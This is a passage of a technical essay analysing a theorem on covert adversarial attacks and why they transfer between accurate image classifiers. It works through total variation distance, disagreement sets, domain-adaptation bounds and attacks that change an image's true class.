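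But real pixels are not independent, so the model may overstate or understate the distance. Suppose all the pixels of an image rise and fall together, so that one number determines the whole image. Adding 0.03 standard deviations to every pixel then only brightens the image slightly, and the distance stays at 0.012 however many pixels there are. A perturbation is easier to detect when it moves photographs in a direction in which they hardly vary than when it resembles the ways they already differ from each other.

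In the extreme case, ordinary inputs do not vary at all in some directions, so they lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. For example, a program that doubles the width of every photograph by repeating each column of pixels produces images whose columns come in identical pairs. If an attack changes one pixel but not its copy, the event "all pairs are identical" has probability 1 for ordinary images and 0 for attacked ones, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, however small the change.

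A single attacked image is enough to detect such an attack. Avital and colleagues note that one sample suffices to distinguish two distributions when they are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. If the attack moves only some of the inputs off the surface, the total variation distance is at least the fraction of inputs it moves off.

A distance of 1 can also come from an unimportant detail. Pixels in an 8-bit image take only 256 values, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that adds 0.001 to a grey pixel produces a value that no ordinary image contains, so it has a distance of 1. Yet rounding to the nearest permitted value undoes the attack and brings the distance to 0.

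Kontorovich uses the data processing inequality, under which applying the same operation to both distributions can never increase the distance between them. Rounding, shrinking or compressing every upload may therefore remove evidence of an attack, but cannot create any. The inequality also gives a lower bound on the distance. If ordinary and attacked photographs differ by 0.2 in how often they have some simple property, such as high average brightness, the distance is at least 0.2.

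Photographs probably lie near a thin surface rather than exactly on one, in which case the size of the step matters again. If ordinary images vary around the surface according to a bell curve, a fixed step of six standard deviations away from it gives a total variation distance of 0.997, even though that step could be tiny compared with the differences between one photograph and another. A small attack radius therefore doesn't prove that an attack is covert, and how far actual attacks shift the distribution has to be measured.

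Ignoring small differences between inputs could avoid this sensitivity, but the theorem could not use a definition of covertness that did so, because two classifiers that agree on x may disagree on a point very close to x. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this kind of tolerance to define an "adversarial total-variation" between two classes of inputs. In terms of couplings, it ignores differences between paired inputs that are small enough for an attacker to bridge, and it equals the ordinary total variation distance when the allowed attack distance is zero. A similar tolerance in the definition of covertness would make every attack within the tolerated radius perfectly covert.

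### Covertness and human perception

Researchers usually justify a small attack radius by saying that people won't notice the change. Yang and colleagues present ρ-covertness as a formal version of the general aim of adversarial attacks, but people may notice a ρ-covert attack and miss one that isn't ρ-covert. The table compares three simple attacks, which need not be effective.

| Attack | Person who also sees the original | Person who sees only the attacked image | Best possible detector |
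|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to grey pixels, between the 8-bit values | notices nothing | notices nothing | always right |
| Replace each photograph with an unrelated ordinary one | notices at once | cannot tell | right 50% of the time |
| Turn 5% of photographs into static | notices those 5% | notices those 5% | right 52.5% of the time |

The first attack is imperceptible to people but not covert at all, because the best detector can use patterns they cannot see. In the second, the attacked photographs have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, so the distance is zero even though a photograph of a cat may have become one of a dog. Unlike an attack radius, covertness does not require A(x) to resemble x. The static is obvious to anyone, but ρ-covertness limits only the average over all inputs, so an attack can be conspicuous on a few of them.

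Covertness does protect the attacker from a human moderator who looks at each upload without seeing the original. Such a moderator is a detector, so the limits on detectors apply. If the attack is 0.05-covert, the moderator's rejection rate is at most five percentage points higher for attacked photographs than for ordinary ones. An attack radius gives no such guarantee. It relies on evidence about human eyesight and does not establish what a statistical test could find.

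## Why does a covert, effective attack transfer between accurate classifiers?

An operator could use two classifiers, F and G, as a detector by running both on each upload and flagging it whenever their outputs differ. Accurate classifiers rarely differ on ordinary photographs, so this detector raises few false alarms. If an attack is covert, any detector that sees only the incoming photograph flags attacked photographs at a rate that exceeds its false alarm rate by at most ρ. F and G therefore also rarely differ on attacked photographs. When they agree on one and F is wrong, G is wrong too. Yang and colleagues state the agreement result as Lemma 5 and the transfer result as Theorem 6.

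### Lemma 5: F and G mostly agree on attacked inputs

Suppose F and G each have a risk of at most ε, and the attack A is ρ-covert. Then, by Lemma 5,

Pr(F(A(x)) ≠ G(A(x))) ≤ 2ε + ρ.

The proof uses the disagreement set D, the inputs on which F and G give different outputs. P(D) is the share of ordinary inputs that fall in D, and Q(D) is the share of attacked inputs that do.

1. F and G differ on A(x) exactly when A(x) is in D, so the probability on the left is Q(D).
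2. Total variation distance is the largest gap between P and Q on any event, and D is an event. Therefore Q(D) ≤ P(D) + ρ.
3. If F and G give different outputs for an ordinary input x, they cannot both be right. Therefore P(D) ≤ Pr(F(x) ≠ y or G(x) ≠ y).
4. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is at most ε + ε, so P(D) ≤ 2ε.

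Steps 2 and 4 together give Q(D) ≤ 2ε + ρ. For example, if both risks are 5% and the attack is 0.05-covert, F and G differ on at most 15% of attacked photographs.

The argument uses covertness only in step 2 and accuracy only in step 4. Yang and colleagues write their proof in terms of the set where F and G agree. The result is the same, because the probabilities that P and Q assign to a set differ by the same amount as those they assign to its complement.

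They read the lemma as support for the intuition that accurate classifiers have nearby decision boundaries (the surfaces that separate inputs with different predicted labels). "Nearby" here can only mean that few inputs fall between the two boundaries. The lemma does not limit the distance between them, so they may be far apart in a region where ordinary and attacked inputs rarely fall.

### Theorem 6: the attack also works on G

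Theorem 6 adds the assumption that A is (δ, F)-effective. Its conclusion is that A is (δ + 2ε + ρ, G)-effective, or

Pr(G(A(x)) ≠ y) ≥ 1 − δ − 2ε − ρ.

To prove it, suppose the attack fails on G, so that G(A(x)) = y. There are two possibilities. If F(A(x)) = y as well, the attack has also failed on F, which happens with probability at most δ. If F(A(x)) ≠ y, then F and G differ on A(x), which happens with probability at most 2ε + ρ by Lemma 5. A second use of the union bound gives

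Pr(G(A(x)) = y) ≤ δ + 2ε + ρ,

and subtracting both sides from 1 gives the theorem. With δ = 0.06 and ε = ρ = 0.05, the attack makes G err on at least 79% of inputs.

The first line of the published proof has a misprint. It bounds Pr(g(x) ≠ y), which is G's error rate on ordinary photographs, instead of Pr(g(A(x)) ≠ y). The rest of the proof compares F's output with the true label y, as the definition of effectiveness requires. A proof that starts from prediction change, F(A(x)) ≠ F(x), also needs F to have classified the original correctly. This subtracts another ε from the guarantee, which falls to 1 − δ − 3ε − ρ.

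### Why the distribution of inputs is enough

An attack's success depends on labels, but covertness concerns only inputs. The proof still works because the disagreement set D is a set of inputs. We can tell whether a photograph is in D by comparing the outputs of F and G on it, without knowing its true label or the original from which the attacker made it.

F errs under attack when its output on A(x) differs from the label of x. This event depends on both the attacked photograph and the original label, so covertness does not directly limit its probability. F can therefore err on 5% of ordinary inputs and 94% of attacked ones even though the two input distributions differ by only 0.05.

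Defining covertness on pairs of photographs and labels would make it too strong to be useful here, because no attack that is highly effective against an accurate classifier could be covert. F's output on the photograph differs from the paired label with probability at most ε for ordinary pairs (x, y) and at least 1 − δ for attacked pairs (A(x), y). The total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs is therefore at least 1 − δ − ε, or 0.89 in the example.

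The total variation distance covers all events, so step 2 holds even if the attacker doesn't know D or G. If A is ρ-covert and effective against an accurate F, the guarantee applies to every classifier with risk at most ε, including one trained later or trained specifically to resist attacks. The proof does not depend on how F and G were trained, on the size of the perturbation, or on whether the attacker built A against F.

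### More than two classes

Yang and colleagues state Theorem 6 for classifiers with the labels −1 and 1, but their proof never uses this restriction. Suppose the labels are "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and the attack makes F label a cat "dog". If G agrees with F, then G is also wrong. Step 3 of the lemma also holds, because at least one classifier must be wrong whenever F and G differ. With three labels, both can be wrong, for instance if one outputs "dog" and the other "rabbit" for a cat.

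The argument proves slightly more than the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ − 2ε − ρ, F and G give the *same* wrong label on the attacked input. This matters for targeted attacks, because if A makes F output a chosen label t with probability at least 1 − α, then it makes G output t with probability at least 1 − α − 2ε − ρ.

The theorem applies to both targeted and untargeted attacks, so a targeted attack cannot be covert if it nearly always works on an accurate surrogate but almost never works on an accurate target.

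### Replacing 2ε with a measured disagreement

The term 2ε is a worst case and can be made smaller when more is known. If F and G have different risks, ε_F and ε_G, step 4 gives ε_F + ε_G. For a surrogate with a risk of 10% and a target with a risk of 2%, the term is then 12 percentage points, whereas using the larger risk for both would give 20.

Knowing P(D) itself is better still, because two classifiers that each have a risk of 5% can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of ordinary inputs, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 photographs, there are 80 originals that exactly one of the two classifiers gets wrong, so with two labels P(D) is 0.08 instead of 0.10.

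Measuring P(D) requires only the outputs of both classifiers on a sample of ordinary, unlabeled inputs. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves a different result about transfer, but its basic assumption is also about the disagreement rate. It mentions low risk as one way to satisfy this assumption, since two classifiers with risks of at most d/2 disagree on at most a fraction d of inputs.

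### Replacing ρ with the shift on D

The proof uses the total variation distance on a single event, D. The exact relation is

Q(D) = P(D) + s, where s = Q(D) − P(D).

The shift s is at most ρ and may be much smaller, or even negative, if the attack moves inputs out of D. Replacing both worst-case terms reduces the theorem to

Pr(G(A(x)) ≠ y) ≥ 1 − δ − Q(D).

In this form, low risk and covertness matter only because they keep Q(D) small. Any other reason for F and G to agree on attacked inputs would have the same effect.

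In the invented example, the attack makes both classifiers err on 770 photographs, only F err on 170, and only G err on 30. Q(D) is therefore 0.20, and s is 0.12. With δ = 0.06, the refined bound guarantees that G errs on at least 74% of attacked photographs, and it actually errs on 80%. The highest error rate the original theorem could guarantee is 72%, because ρ cannot be smaller than s.

The gain is much larger when an attack makes a detectable change that the classifiers ignore. If a 0.05-covert attack also adds 0.001 to one grey pixel in each 8-bit image, the total variation distance rises to 1 and the original theorem becomes vacuous. But if F and G both round pixels to the permitted values first, their outputs stay the same, and s is still at most 0.05.

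Researchers in domain adaptation, who study classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another, ran into the same problem with total variation distance. An early bound on a classifier's error after such a shift used the L1 distance between the input distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) objects that the L1 distance cannot be estimated from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions, and that the bound is very loose because the distance does not depend on which classifiers are in use.

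The usual remedy is to fix a collection H of classifiers and consider only the sets on which two members of H disagree, which gives a measure called the HΔH-divergence. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) explains that half of this divergence is the largest change in how often any two classifiers in H disagree when one distribution replaces the other. If F and G are in H, that largest change can replace ρ in step 2. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that related divergences can be estimated from finite unlabelled samples if the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of its flexibility, is finite. If H contains every possible classifier, the restriction disappears and the measure is total variation distance again.

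Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object that bounds based on the HΔH-divergence are often intractable to compute and usually vacuous in practice. A rich collection of classifiers is likely to contain some pair, unrelated to the classifier of interest, whose disagreement separates the two distributions almost perfectly. They instead use the disagreement discrepancy of two particular classifiers, which is the rate at which the two disagree on shifted inputs minus the rate at which they disagree on ordinary ones. For F and G, this difference equals s.

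The possible replacements for ρ differ in how many targets they cover.

| Shift used in the bound | Events considered | Targets covered |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | All events | Every accurate classifier |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | Disagreement sets of all pairs in H | Every accurate classifier in H, for a surrogate in H |
| Largest discrepancy with F | Disagreement sets of F and each member of H | Every accurate classifier in H |
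| Shift s | D | G alone |

A smaller shift gives a stronger guarantee but requires more knowledge of the target. Computing s means running G on attacked inputs, which an attacker who relies on transfer usually hopes to avoid.

Rosenfeld and Garg addressed the harder problem of bounding a network's error on shifted data without labels, where one of the two "classifiers" is in effect the unknown true labelling. They trained a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the network as much as possible on ordinary inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on shifted ones. Their bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy with the network is at least as large as that of the true labels. The bound held in nearly all of their tests on image benchmarks, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

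A defender who doesn't know the surrogate could use the same search. Given G, ordinary photographs and a batch of attacked ones, the defender would look for the classifier in H with the largest discrepancy from G. If the search finds the maximum, the result limits the shift s for every surrogate in H. If it stops short, it underestimates the discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that such an underestimate makes the error bound look tighter but may make it false. Its experiments include adversarially chosen data as well as natural shifts.

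An estimate of Q(D) from a sample also needs a margin for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, Q(D) exceeds the share of disagreements observed in n independent attacked inputs by at most √(ln 20 / (2n)). This margin is 0.039 for 1,000 photographs and 0.012 for 10,000. If F and G disagree on 200 of 1,000 attacked photographs, the upper bound on Q(D) is 0.2 + 0.039 = 0.239. Rosenfeld and Garg add a similar term to their bound.

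### Other measures of transfer, and several targets

The same method also bounds transferability, which requires both classifiers to be right before the attack and wrong after it. This can fail only if F or G was wrong about the original, the attack fails on F, or A(x) is in D. By the union bound,

transferability ≥ 1 − 2ε − δ − (2ε + ρ) = 1 − δ − 4ε − ρ.

Substituting the conclusion of Theorem 6 into the general lower bound on transferability would give only 1 − 2δ − 4ε − ρ, because this counts the failures on F twice.

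Let a be the probability that the attack makes F err. Both classifiers err with probability at least a − Q(D), so the fooling rate, the share of examples fooling F that also fool G, is at least 1 − Q(D)/a. For example, if the attack fools F 40% of the time and F and G disagree on 20% of attacked inputs, the fooling rate is at least 50%.

An attacker may also want one image to defeat several targets at once, such as all the members of an ensemble. Suppose there are k targets, and that they and the surrogate all have risk at most ε. All k + 1 classifiers are right about an ordinary input with probability at least 1 − (k + 1)ε, so they fail to agree unanimously on at most a share (k + 1)ε of ordinary inputs. The corresponding share of attacked inputs is at most ρ higher. The attack therefore fools all k targets with the same image with probability at least

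1 − δ − (k + 1)ε − ρ.

For three targets and δ = ε = ρ = 0.05, this is 70%. Applying Lemma 5 to each target separately and adding up the failures would give only 50%, because that counts both the shift in distribution and the surrogate's errors three times. Adding accurate members to an ensemble thus gives little protection against an attack this covert.

### An upper limit on transfer

Yang and colleagues state only the lower bound, but Lemma 5 treats F and G alike, so exchanging them in the proof of Theorem 6 gives an upper bound too. If the attack fools G but not F, then A(x) is in D. Therefore

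Pr(G(A(x)) ≠ y) ≤ Pr(F(A(x)) ≠ y) + 2ε + ρ.

Together, the two bounds mean that a ρ-covert attack has nearly the same success rate on all classifiers with risk at most ε. Any two of these success rates differ by at most 2ε + ρ.

The upper bound helps a defender who wants to rule out a particular attack. Suppose a covert attack makes F err on 10% of inputs. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.10, it makes G err on at most 30%. The bound requires the attack's measured success rate on F, or at least a maximum for it, because (δ, F)-effectiveness sets only a minimum.

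The upper bound also limits what a defence can achieve. If a covert attack fools an ordinary accurate classifier 95% of the time and 2ε + ρ is 0.20, it cannot fool an equally accurate classifier with a defence just 20% of the time. If the measured rate is 20%, at least one assumption is false, and the attack was probably less covert than supposed.

### An attack that reaches the bound

Each step of the proof allows for a worst case, and these can all occur together. Suppose ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, and half of the ordinary photographs show cats and half show dogs. F and G both classify 90% of ordinary photographs correctly. F alone misclassifies 5%, G alone misclassifies the other 5%, and each group is half cats and half dogs.

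The attack replaces each photograph with another ordinary one. For every 100 photographs of cats, it chooses the replacements at random as follows:

- 75 are photographs of dogs that both classifiers label correctly.
- 20 are photographs that F labels "dog" and G labels "cat". Ten of them show cats, which F mislabels, and ten show dogs, which G mislabels.
- 5 are photographs of cats that both classifiers label correctly.

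The attack treats dogs the same way, with the two labels swapped. In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to the animal in the photograph, while the last two columns compare each classifier's output with the label of the original.

| Kind of photograph | Share of ordinary inputs | Share of attacked inputs | Attack fools F | Attack fools G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers right | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
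| F alone wrong | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| G alone wrong | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The bottom two kinds make up D. In the last kind, the attack doesn't fool G even though G mislabels the new photograph. For example, suppose the attack replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog that G mislabels as a cat. G's output matches the original label, so the attack has failed on G. F correctly outputs "dog", which differs from the original label, so the attack has succeeded on F.

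Half the sum of the absolute changes is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10. There are no other differences, because the replacements are drawn at random from the ordinary photographs of each kind, and cats and dogs remain equally common. The total variation distance is therefore exactly ρ = 0.10. The attack fools F 95% of the time, which is 1 − δ, and G 75% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.10.

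The two classifiers never mislabel the same ordinary photograph, so P(D) is 2ε. The attack increases the share of photographs in D by the full ρ. It fools F but not G everywhere in D, so its failures on F all lie outside D and the union bound holds with equality. The same construction works for any positive ε, ρ and δ with δ + 2ε + ρ ≤ 1, so no formula that uses only these three numbers can guarantee more transfer.

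The attack is artificial. It changes the animal in most photographs, which covertness permits, and it sends extra photographs to the places where the attack fails against G. An attacker would need to know G to arrange this and would have no reason to do so. The example proves that the bound is the best possible, but attacks that satisfy the same assumptions may transfer much better.

### The guarantee in numbers

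The next table gives both limits on G's error rate under attack, when F's error rate under attack is known exactly.

| F errs under attack | Risk ε of each classifier | ρ | G errs at least | G errs at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 96% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.10 | 75% | 100% |
| 95% | 20% | 0.10 | 45% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 35% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.85 | 0% (vacuous) | 100% |
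| 60% | 5% | 0.10 | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.10 | 0% (vacuous) | 30% |

Raising the risk of both classifiers by one percentage point lowers the guarantee by two points, and raising ρ by 0.01 lowers it by one point. Accurate classifiers have low risk, so most of the uncertainty comes from ρ, which can be anything up to 1.

### What an attacker or a defender can know

An attacker can find δ and the risk of F by running F on labelled photographs, with and without the attack. The risk of G is harder to find. As *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* points out, many online services avoid disclosing information about their learning algorithms. The attacker may have a published accuracy figure, or may assume that a commercial product works well. Either could mislead the attacker if G's users upload different kinds of photographs from those the attacker has, because both risks in the theorem must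 refer to the same distribution P.

The refined bounds are of little use to this attacker. Estimating P(D) or Q(D) takes many outputs from G, and an attacker who can get them could instead send G attacked photographs with known original labels and count G's errors.

A defender, by contrast, has G and a sample of real uploads, but usually neither F nor the attack strategy. The defender can measure the risk of G but has to guess δ. The defender could get the missing numbers by training a stand-in for F and attacking it, but could then also test the attack on G directly. The bound on Q(D) is more useful when the defender has a batch of suspicious uploads but not the originals or their labels. The defender can count how often G and the stand-in disagree on the batch, and this rate limits how far apart the attack's success rates on the two classifiers can be.

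Neither side can easily find ρ. Samples can show that an attack is *not* covert, because the difference in probability of any one event, including D, is a lower bound on the distance. The theorem requires an upper bound, and without further assumptions about the distributions, no finite sample can provide a useful one. An attacker can obtain an upper bound by design, as in the cat and dog example, where the replacement rule fixes the distribution of attacked photographs, but the usual gradient attacks follow no such rule.

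## Does the theorem cover attacks that leave the true class unchanged?

Theorem 6 applies to every classifier with risk at most ε, including a perfect one that always outputs the true class. If a covert attack fools an accurate F on 94% of photographs, it must therefore also change the perfect classifier's output on most of them. That output changes only if the attack changes the photograph's true class, for example from cat to dog. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that an attack transfers if it leaves the true class unchanged.

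### The limit for class-preserving attacks

Assume that each input x has exactly one true class c(x), and that an ordinary input's label y is its true class. An attack A is class-preserving if A(x) always has the same true class as x. Let E be the error set of F, the set of all inputs that F misclassifies relative to their true class.

1. F has risk at most ε, so P(E) ≤ ε.
2. The attack is ρ-covert and E is a set of inputs, so Q(E) ≤ ε + ρ.
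3. The attack preserves the class, so y is also the true class of A(x). The attack therefore fools F exactly when A(x) is in E.
4. The attack fools F with probability at least 1 − δ, so 1 − δ ≤ ε + ρ.

Rearranging the last line and adding 2ε to both sides gives δ + 2ε + ρ ≥ 1 + ε. By Theorem 6, G errs with probability at least 1 − (δ + 2ε + ρ). This lower bound is at most −ε, so it is vacuous for every class-preserving attack, whatever the values of δ, ε and ρ.

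For ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.10, a class-preserving attack can raise F's error rate to at most 15%. An attack reaches this limit if it takes 10% of the photographs, all of which F labels correctly, and replaces them with photographs of the same animal that F mislabels.

Conversely, a class-preserving attack that fools F 94% of the time must have a total variation distance of at least 0.89, so the best possible detector is right at least 94.5% of the time. The proof gives a detector that reaches this accuracy by flagging F's errors, but an operator would need the true labels to run it.

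The upper bound on transfer also becomes redundant. The same four steps apply to G, so its error rate on attacked inputs is at most ε + ρ, however well the attack works on F. In the earlier example where F erred on 10%, Lemma 5 limited G's error rate to 30%, but the direct limit for a class-preserving attack is 15%.

### The class-change rate

Now suppose the attack changes the true class with probability κ. If it fools F, then either A(x) is in E or the class has changed, so

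1 − δ ≤ ε + ρ + κ.

Subtracting 2ε + ρ from both sides limits what Theorem 6 can guarantee:

1 − δ − 2ε − ρ ≤ κ − ε.

The theorem can thus guarantee transfer only if the attack changes the true class at a rate above ε. The table gives the smallest possible rate for some of the earlier numerical examples.

| F errs under attack | Risk ε | ρ | G errs at least | Class-change rate κ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
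| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 96% | 97% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 80% | 85% |
| 95% | 20% | 0.10 | 45% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 35% | 40% |
| 60% | 5% | 0.10 | 40% | 45% |

### Published versions of the limit

The ideas needed here have been published in work on other questions. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) assumed that adversarial examples still belong to their original class. They argued in words that these examples must have a different distribution from the class's training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They didn't specify how different the distributions must be.

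*A Research Agenda* (2019) likewise observes that most attacks work by breaking the assumption that test inputs have the same distribution as training inputs. It adds that most research keeps the two distributions "highly similar", but only in the sense that each attacked input is a slightly modified ordinary one. The total variation distance between them can still be close to 1.

A numerical version comes from domain adaptation. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) bounds a two-label classifier's error on a new distribution by the sum of its error on the old distribution, the L1 distance between the input distributions, and the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. For an attack, the new distribution consists of attacked inputs with their original labels. The average difference between the labelling rules over attacked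 inputs is then κ, and the bound becomes 1 − δ ≤ ε + 2ρ + κ.

The factor of 2 appears because the L1 distance is twice the total variation distance. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, proves a version without this factor, but averages the labelling difference over the old inputs. Averaging over the new inputs instead gives the limit derived above. Ben-David and colleagues expected the labelling difference to be small in practice. That is reasonable when a spam filter gets a new user, but not when an attacker may replace one animal with another.

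### The swap attack

Suppose half of all ordinary photographs show cats and half show dogs. The swap attack replaces each cat photograph with a random ordinary dog photograph, and each dog photograph with a random ordinary cat photograph. The attacked photographs are still half cats and half dogs and have the same distribution as the originals, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero.

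If F has a risk of 5%, it labels 95% of the new photographs correctly. Its output for these differs from the original label, so the attack succeeds. F mislabels the other 5%, and because there are only two labels, it gives them the original label and the attack fails. The same is true of G, so the attack fools each classifier 95% of the time.

With δ = ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0, Theorem 6 guarantees that G errs at least 85% of the time. This is correct, but both classifiers label the new photographs as accurately as ever. Their correct answers count as errors under the definition, which uses labels that no longer apply.

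The swap attack's success rate on any classifier equals that classifier's accuracy. It always fools a perfect classifier, fools a random guesser half the time, and never fools a classifier that is always wrong. Yang and colleagues call low risk a potential liability. Against this attack it is one, but only because of how the definition scores the answers.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives a similar example with numbers. A transformation maps two labelled data sets onto the interval from 0 to 1 so that their input distributions coincide. In one data set the label is 1 for numbers above ½, and in the other it is 1 for numbers below ½. Every classifier is wrong about each number in exactly one of the data sets, so its two error rates add up to 1.

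A covert attack cannot swap this many inputs if one class is rare. If a share q of ordinary inputs belongs to the rarer of two classes, a ρ-covert attack can move at most q of all inputs out of that class and at most q + ρ into it, so κ ≤ 2q + ρ. The theorem's guarantee is then at most 2q + ρ − ε. For example, suppose 1% of uploads break a website's rules, and the filter that looks for them has a risk of 0.5%. The theorem can then guarantee at most 6.5% for any 0.05-covert attack, even one that changes the class.

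### Covertness on inputs and labels together

The swap attack is covert because the definition doesn't involve labels. A stricter definition could limit τ, the total variation distance between ordinary pairs (x, y) and attacked pairs (A(x), y). An attack fools F with probability at most ε + τ, by the earlier argument about such pairs.

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) presents the same inequality as the simplest bound in domain adaptation. By this inequality, if τ is 0.05 and the risk is 5%, no attack of any kind succeeds more than 10% of the time. With τ in place of ρ, the guarantee in Theorem 6 is always at most −ε.

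The distance τ satisfies

max(ρ, κ) ≤ τ ≤ ρ + κ,

where ρ is the exact distance between the input distributions. Ignoring the labels cannot increase the distance, so τ is at least ρ. It is also at least κ, because the event "the label is not the input's true class" has probability 0 for ordinary pairs and κ for attacked ones. For the upper bound, suppose we give every attacked input its own true class as its label. This changes a share κ of the labels, and the remaining distance is ρ, because each label now depends only on the input.

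A class-preserving attack has κ = 0, so τ equals ρ and the stricter definition makes no difference. The swap attack has τ = 1, the largest possible value.

### How often do real attacks change the true class?

Researchers usually assume that κ is zero, and some build this into their definitions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires the original and altered inputs to have the same true class. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) does not count a perturbation as adversarial if it changes the class that a reference classifier assigns.

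Experiments rarely check whether an attack leaves the true class unchanged. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) compares the model's output with the original label, as Yang and colleagues do. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) recomputes the true class of each attacked input when the data are synthetic, but not in its realistic tests.

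According to *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), small perturbations do not change the true class of natural data such as images or voice. The original label is therefore a sensible standard for identifying real errors, but κ is then zero and Theorem 6 is vacuous.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) checked whether attacked images kept their true class, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers attacked 10,000 test images within a max-norm radius of 8/255, and a network trained to resist attacks misclassified 2,629 of them. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 then classified the misclassified images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

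By this standard 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, and the rest showed no clear object. The class therefore clearly changed in about 2.8% of the test set, or 7.3% counting the ambiguous images. Even with κ at 7.3%, the theorem could guarantee at most 7.3% minus the risk. Attacks on ordinary networks probably change the class less often, since those networks tend to fail after smaller and less meaningful changes to the image.

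Small perturbations change the true class much more often when an attacker designs them to. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested such attacks on 40 people. For the attack that limits the number of altered pixels, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 images and on the original label for 34. The other 11 images did not reach 70% agreement on any label. These attacks are meant to change what people see without changing the classifier's output. If an attack succeeds, the output is wrong for the new image but still matches the original label, so the attack counts as a failure under (δ, F)-effectiveness.

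### Small and effective, but not covert

Attacks that leave the true class unchanged can be highly effective with a small radius. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) call an attack consistent if it flips the model's output without changing the score that determines the true label. If both the model and the true labelling rule are linear, a consistent attack must move the input at right angles to the labelling rule's weight vector. For normally distributed inputs, they derive the exact probability that a consistent attack exists within a given radius.

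Their formula applies to the earlier model of a colour image as 150,528 independent standard normal numbers. If F's weights point 9 degrees away from the true weights, F has a risk of 5%, and a consistent attack with Euclidean radius R exists for a share 2Φ(R sin 9°) − 1 of inputs. For R = 12, which is only about 3% of a typical input's length of 388, that share is 94%.

The attack moves each input along the part of F's weights that is perpendicular to the true weights. If it always uses the full radius, it moves the input 12 standard deviations in this direction, while ordinary inputs rarely lie more than four standard deviations from the mean. A detector that measures only this direction is almost always right, so the total variation distance is close to 1. The limit already implied that the distance was at least 0.89.

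### Replies on behalf of the theorem

Lemma 5 also covers class-preserving attacks, so it arguably still supports the intuition that accurate classifiers have boundaries close to each other where the data are dense. But agreement helps an attacker only if the classifiers agree on a wrong answer. F and G are both right about at least 1 − 2ε of ordinary inputs, so under a covert attack they both identify the true class of at least 1 − 2ε − ρ of attacked inputs, which is 85% when ε = ρ = 0.05. If the attack preserves the class, these correct outputs also match the original label, so the intuition explains why such an attack usually fails on both classifiers.

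*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) found something similar in an experiment with artificial images. The researchers controlled the program that generated the images, so they knew which images it could produce. Ordinary attacks fooled a classifier trained on 66 million samples, but the program could not have produced the altered images. Restricting the attack to images the program could produce reduced its effectiveness by over 90%. The remaining successes involved images near the true boundary between classes, which people also found harder to classify. This restriction is weaker than covertness, because an attack could still produce rare images more often than the program does.

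Another reply is that many inputs do not have a single true class. A photograph may contain several objects, so an output that differs from the official label is not always a mistake. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes an attack that cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.31% to 7.96%. Crowd workers who saw the whole attacked images accepted 22.01% of the network's new labels as relevant.

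The limit still holds if ambiguity is the only complication. Suppose each photograph has a probability for each label, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" for a photograph of both animals. Suppose also that the attack leaves these probabilities unchanged, and that the attacker chooses A(x) without knowing which label the photograph received. The chance that a label drawn from these probabilities contradicts F's output then depends only on the attacked photograph. Averaged over ordinary photographs, this chance is the risk of F, and a ρ-covert attack can raise the average by at most ρ. The attack therefore succeeds at most ε + ρ of the time. If the attack shifts the label probabilities, the average total variation distance between the old and new probabilities replaces κ.

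The true class may also be undefined for images unlike any in the ordinary data. The definition in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses the probability of each label given the image, so it works only for images that can occur in that data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* instead bases the true class on human judgement, which extends to altered images, and adds a label for images that belong to no relevant class.

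The limit holds under either approach. We can expand the error set E to include every input that never occurs in ordinary data. This leaves P(E) unchanged, so Q(E) is still at most ε + ρ, and we don't have to define true classes for those inputs. Only class changes among the remaining inputs count towards κ.

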